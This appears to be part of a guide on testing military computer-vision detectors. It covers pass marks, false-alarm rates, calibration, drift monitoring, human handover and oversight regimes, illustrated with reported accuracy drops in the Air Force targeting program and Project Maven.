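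| Who checked it | A team that didn't build the simulator |

The file should include comparisons that went badly. NRTK's documentation is a good example because it lists the checks that are still unfinished. The file should also state which real images the developers used to tune the simulator, so that nobody also counts those images as evidence that the simulator works.

The evidence applies only to the detectors in the comparison, and a new one may respond differently to the same images, as the cone study showed. Testers should therefore repeat at least a small comparison with real images whenever they change the detector, its training images, the camera or the simulator. The next section covers the choice of pass mark.

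## Deciding whether a system is good enough and watching it in service

After a system is tested, someone has to decide whether its scores are high enough and what to do when conditions change. Two well-known military cases show how hard this is, partly because so little is public about how the results were measured.

### Two cases from the field

Defense One reported the first case in 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental US Air Force program was first given data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle, then data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence was 90%.

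The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change caused the failure. The figures are a spoken estimate, and the article doesn't give the number of images or the accuracy before the change.

The second case is Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) repeats figures that Bloomberg published in February 2024. Soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow and doesn't say whether the soldiers and Maven saw the same images.

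Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg article, published a book on Maven in 2026. In a Wire China interview, *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), she says algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, scores fell to between 10 and 30%. The algorithms failed to recognise tanks and couldn't tell intact ones from those with their turrets blown off. Scores recovered after retraining, but she doesn't say how far. She also says Maven's staff had no baseline for human performance, so the 84% figure needs caution.

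Official sources are more positive but less specific. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from NGA, the US mapping and imagery agency that runs Maven's image analysis, lists models that "meet or exceed human" performance among the programme's successes, but gives no figures or test method. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

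The reported losses are at least plausible. In the ACDC study of Swiss streets, a network's score fell from 80 to 35 in bad conditions and rose to 75 after training on similar images.

### Setting a pass mark

A robustness curve plots a model's score against the severity of one condition. The table gives invented curves for two truck detectors, with the share of days on which each level of visibility occurs.

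| Visibility | Share of days | Recall of detector A | Recall of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 km | 70% | 92% | 86% |
| 10 km | 15% | 90% | 84% |
| 5 km | 10% | 84% | 80% |
| 3 km | 4% | 60% | 74% |
| 2 km | 1% | 20% | 62% |
| Weighted average | | 89% | 84% |

Detector A has the better average but misses four trucks in five on the haziest days. For a delivery company that may not matter much. An opponent who knows about the weakness will wait for haze, so a military user should require a minimum score in the worst condition as well as a good average. A minimum of 60% in every condition would rule out A. Alternatively, the user could buy A but stop relying on it when visibility drops below about 4 km, where its curve passes through 70%.

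The lower end of the score's confidence interval, not just the score itself, should be above the pass mark. If the pass mark is 80% recall, a detector that finds 85 of 100 independent trucks hasn't yet passed, because its 95% interval starts at about 76%.

Users also need to know how well people would do without the system on the same images, with the same time limit and in the same bad weather. It is often most relevant to test how well people do when working with the system. ExecutiveGov describes a planned US government evaluation system, "Mystic Depot", that would compare systems alone, people alone and people working with systems.

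Testing accuracy on single frames can overlook problems that make a system unusable. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven's first algorithms in Somalia judged each video frame separately, so their detections flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using them. One remedy is to show a detection only if it appears in at least three of the last five frames. If frames were independent, this would raise recall from 60% to 68%, but would lower it from 30% to 16%. A filter that improves recall in clear weather can therefore lower it in snow, so testers should score the system with the filter switched on.

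### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an area spans 10,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain a vehicle, and assume the detector raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty tiles. The table uses the Maven percentages as if they were recall.

| Recall | Vehicles found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16.8 | 99.8 | 14% |
| 60% | 12 | 99.8 | 11% |
| 30% | 6 | 99.8 | 6% |

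Even at the soldiers' 84% recall, six alarms in seven are false, because there are 499 empty tiles for every tile with a vehicle. For half the alarms to be true at that recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.17%.

When recall drops from 84% to 30%, the number of alarms falls only from about 117 to 106. An analyst watching that number would have no reason to suspect that the detector now misses 14 of the 20 vehicles.

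A weak detector can still be useful for searching. At ten seconds per tile, an analyst needs nearly 28 hours to check every tile. Checking 1,000 random tiles takes just under three hours. Those tiles would contain two vehicles on average, and the analyst, at 84% recall, would find 1.7 of them. Checking the 106 alarms from the 30% detector takes 18 minutes and would confirm about five vehicles. According to The Wire China, Maven's supporters similarly argue that algorithms can scan far more territory than people can, and that people then check what the algorithms find.

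That argument depends on the checking. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, quotes an officer describing agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In the example, someone who accepted every alarm would be wrong 86% of the time. If they accepted 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, 62% of the accepted alarms would be true at the higher recall and 36% at the lower one. That may be good enough for deciding where to send a drone for a closer look, but not for deciding what to strike.

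### Calibration

A well-calibrated detector is right about 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. To measure this, testers sort detections into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of detections in group b, N is the total, and the last two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. Here is an example with 100 detections.

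| Detections | Average confidence | Accuracy in clear air | Accuracy in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

In clear air the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.07. If fog lowers accuracy as shown but leaves confidence unchanged, the ECE rises to 0.31. The ECE is always at least the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence, so if Simpson's 90% was an average confidence, the Air Force program's ECE was at least 0.65.

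Confidence often stays high because of how a classifier calculates it. The network gives each class a score z, and the usual formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

The probabilities always add up to 1 over the classes the network was trained on, so the network cannot output "none of these" unless developers add such a class. With scores of 4 for "tank" and 1 for "truck" and T = 1, the probability of "tank" is 95%. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and an unfamiliar background can produce a large difference as easily as a real tank can.

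T is the temperature, which developers can adjust after training. Raising it to 2 in the example lowers the confidence to 82% without changing the answer. Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that this correction works well on images like those used to choose T. But a temperature chosen using images taken in clear air may be wrong in fog. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues found in 2019 that calibration error grew as corruptions became more severe, even for models that were well calibrated on clean images. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks performed best in their tests, but it requires running all of them.

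A change in how common vehicles are can also ruin calibration, even if the images look the same. Suppose developers calibrate the detector with 84% recall on a test set in which half the tiles contain a vehicle. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, 99% of its alarms on that set are true. In the search example, where one tile in 500 contains a vehicle, only 14% are true. Users who can estimate the new frequency can correct for this by multiplying the odds that an alarm is true in the test set (84 to 1) by the new odds of a vehicle (1 to 499) and dividing by the old ones (1 to 1).

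The ECE covers only the detections a model makes. A detector that misses most trucks can be perfectly calibrated on the rest.

### Detecting bad images and handing over to a person

The simplest way to avoid errors is to abstain when confidence is low. In the calibration example, a system that answers only in the top confidence group handles 60% of cases and is right 90% of the time in clear air, compared with 77% if it answers everything. In fog, it still answers 60% of cases, but only 60% of those answers are right. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to choose a confidence threshold that guarantees a limit on the error rate. They could limit top-5 error on ImageNet to 2% while answering almost 60% of the time. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold.

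A system needs a check that doesn't rely on the model's confidence. One option is to measure each image's contrast, sharpness and noise and compare them with the ranges covered in testing. This takes little computation, and the system can show the user the reason for a warning, such as "contrast below tested limit".

Average contrast across the whole image can miss local damage. Manson describes a drop of ocean spray on a boat's only lens interrupting the tracking of a vessel. A drop that covers 100 × 100 pixels takes up 0.5% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image, so it hardly changes the average contrast, but it can completely hide a ship. Measuring each part of the image separately would help, although no such measurement of image quality would flag a sharp picture of an unfamiliar vehicle.

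Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag unfamiliar content, for example by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Researchers score a detector by how often it rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. In OpenOOD v1.5, a 2023 benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the ASH method scored about 96% when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training classes, but only about 78% when they were similar. A new variant of a known tank is more like the second case. The methods also did much worse when the familiar images included corrupted ones, because they flagged known objects in bad pictures as unknown.

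When unusable images are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be false alarms. Suppose 2% of images are unusable, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of usable images. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 180 unusable ones and 490 usable ones. If each flag interrupts an operator, the operator may start to ignore the flags.

Handing an image over to a person helps only if the person can do better than the system. People are good at recognising blurred objects, but nobody can identify a truck that thick fog has completely hidden. In that case the system should request another sensor or a closer view, and mark the area as "not searched". If it reports "no vehicles found", a commander may assume that a road is empty when the system could not see it.

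The person also needs enough time and a real chance to disagree. Manson told Hendrix that the decision process behind Maven's software had involved people at six points. In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and the person at a fourth was becoming a supervisor. People still made the final decision to strike. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Manson distinguishes this from having a person in the loop every time. Ukrainian drone companies told Military Times that they always leave the final strike decision to an operator. Testers can check whether operators use judgment when they approve strikes by mixing known false alarms into an exercise and counting how many the operators reject.

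### Watching for drift

Conditions drift after a system enters service, as seasons change, lenses get dirty, and adversaries repaint their vehicles or buy new ones. In *Overview of the CDAO JATIC program*, Elliot and Mehmood list continuous testing and measuring data drift among the Pentagon's lessons from testing critical AI systems.

Some drift is easy to see without labels. A weekly chart of contrast, noise, the number of alarms and average confidence will show a failing camera or the first snow. False alarms are also easy to count, because people check the alarms anyway.

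Missed vehicles are much harder to count. In the search example with 84% recall, about three vehicles are hidden among nearly 9,900 tiles without an alarm. If an analyst checks 500 of those tiles at random, the chance of finding at least one missed vehicle is only about 15%. If recall fell to 30%, that chance would still be only about 50%, so one week's check could easily miss such a large drop.

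A better check uses vehicles whose positions are already known, such as the user's own trucks or targets found by another sensor. If 20 known trucks pass through the images each week, the detector should find about 17 at 84% recall and six at 30%, so a drop that large should show up within a week. The user's own trucks may look different from the enemy's, so this test is better at revealing problems caused by weather or camera faults than those caused by new enemy equipment.

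Retraining can correct drift if the new images arrive in time. For Ukraine, Maven's staff collected more satellite images, including some of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had the vendors retrain their algorithms. Manson points out that this took time, which an army may not have in the opening days of a war.

Developers should test each new version on the old conditions as well, because fine-tuning on snow may make the model worse in the desert. They should keep a fixed test set for every condition in the operating envelope, run the new version alongside the old one for a while, and keep the old one ready to restore. They should also be careful about training on detections that operators have accepted, because if operators accept them without looking, these labels are no better than the pseudo-labels used in self-training.

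### How the Pentagon tests AI

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which develops shared software for testing AI models. Kitware, a JATIC contractor, writes in *CDAO JATIC* that defence programmes had been building separate tools that often didn't work together. Kitware supplies two of JATIC's tools. NRTK degrades test images, and XAITK maps the parts of an image that most influenced a model's answer. If the map for a picture of a tank highlights the road instead of the tank, the model may have learned a shortcut.

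CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) divides testing into four levels, starting with the model, then the model inside the complete system, then the system with its human users, and finally the whole capability on representative missions against realistic adversaries. Maven's early trouble in Somalia was partly at the middle two levels, since the algorithms fitted badly into older systems and the flickering distracted analysts. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* adds a self-assessment, without pass marks, of whether a programme has continuous monitoring and clear signs for when to retire a system.

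The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which independently oversees operational testing of US weapons, has shrunk. It had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

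Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the auditors are concerned troops could receive equipment with "undocumented shortfalls". In August, Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that the department was withholding unclassified test reports from the public. The cuts affect all weapons, not just those with AI, but vision models add to the testing work because they need retesting every time they are retrained.

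Other agencies have started their own schemes. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) describes a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) pilot to evaluate vision models in a standard way, but does not mention any required scores. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* later reported that NGA had accredited two models, including Maven's. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the agency opened an accreditation campaign in 2026 that ran to 21 July.

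In August, the US standards institute NIST launched a civilian programme that tests models on hidden images (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Hidden test sets prevent developers from training on the test images, by accident or on purpose.

### The EU's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. These systems include safety components of many products and some systems used in policing and border control. Providers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions, make it as resilient as possible to faults and errors, and guard against feedback loops if it keeps learning. Other articles require human oversight and monitoring after sale.

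The Act sets no numerical pass mark, so a provider has to decide, with help from technical standards, what "appropriate" means for a camera in fog. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until 2028.

Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes are exempt from the Act. A military drone's detector can come under the Act if a police force or rescue service uses it for civilian work. Armies can also copy the Act's requirements into their contracts, though the Act doesn't require them to.

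### Is the technology ready?

Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at NGA, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that computer vision is mature enough to detect changes across wide areas and track objects over time. The main barriers she sees are institutional. Classification rules keep images from the developers who need them, analysts prefer to check everything themselves because they are personally accountable for their judgements, and approval processes keep a model fixed while the world changes. She wants machines, rather than analysts, to do the first search by default.

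The Defense One article cites the engineer and former naval aviator Missy Cummings, who describes brittle AI as unable to adapt beyond a narrow set of assumptions. The usual remedy is more data, but armies may have plenty of overhead images of a missile launcher and few from any other angle. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms for recognising Chinese ships still weren't accurate enough, despite an enormous collection of images.

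The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they often have different tasks in mind. A search tool can be worth having at 30% recall if people check its alarms and know what it misses, but choosing a target requires far better performance. Pierson herself notes that targeting may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, and that models trained on a fixed dataset can quickly go out of date. Her case rests mostly on examples of use, such as Maven and China's ship tracking, rather than on measured accuracy in new conditions. The reported collapses in performance in the Philippines and Ukraine are a good reason to treat each new region as untested. If manual scanning becomes rare, users lose one way to notice missed vehicles and would need regular checks with known vehicles instead.

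Both sides want frequent retraining. Pierson proposes that approval should cover retraining, updates and monitoring from the start, which makes sense only if someone can test each new version quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider can describe planned changes in the original assessment, and changes within that plan don't require a new assessment. A military version of this rule could fix the test images and the minimum score for each condition in advance, so that a retrained model could enter service within days, but only if it passes.
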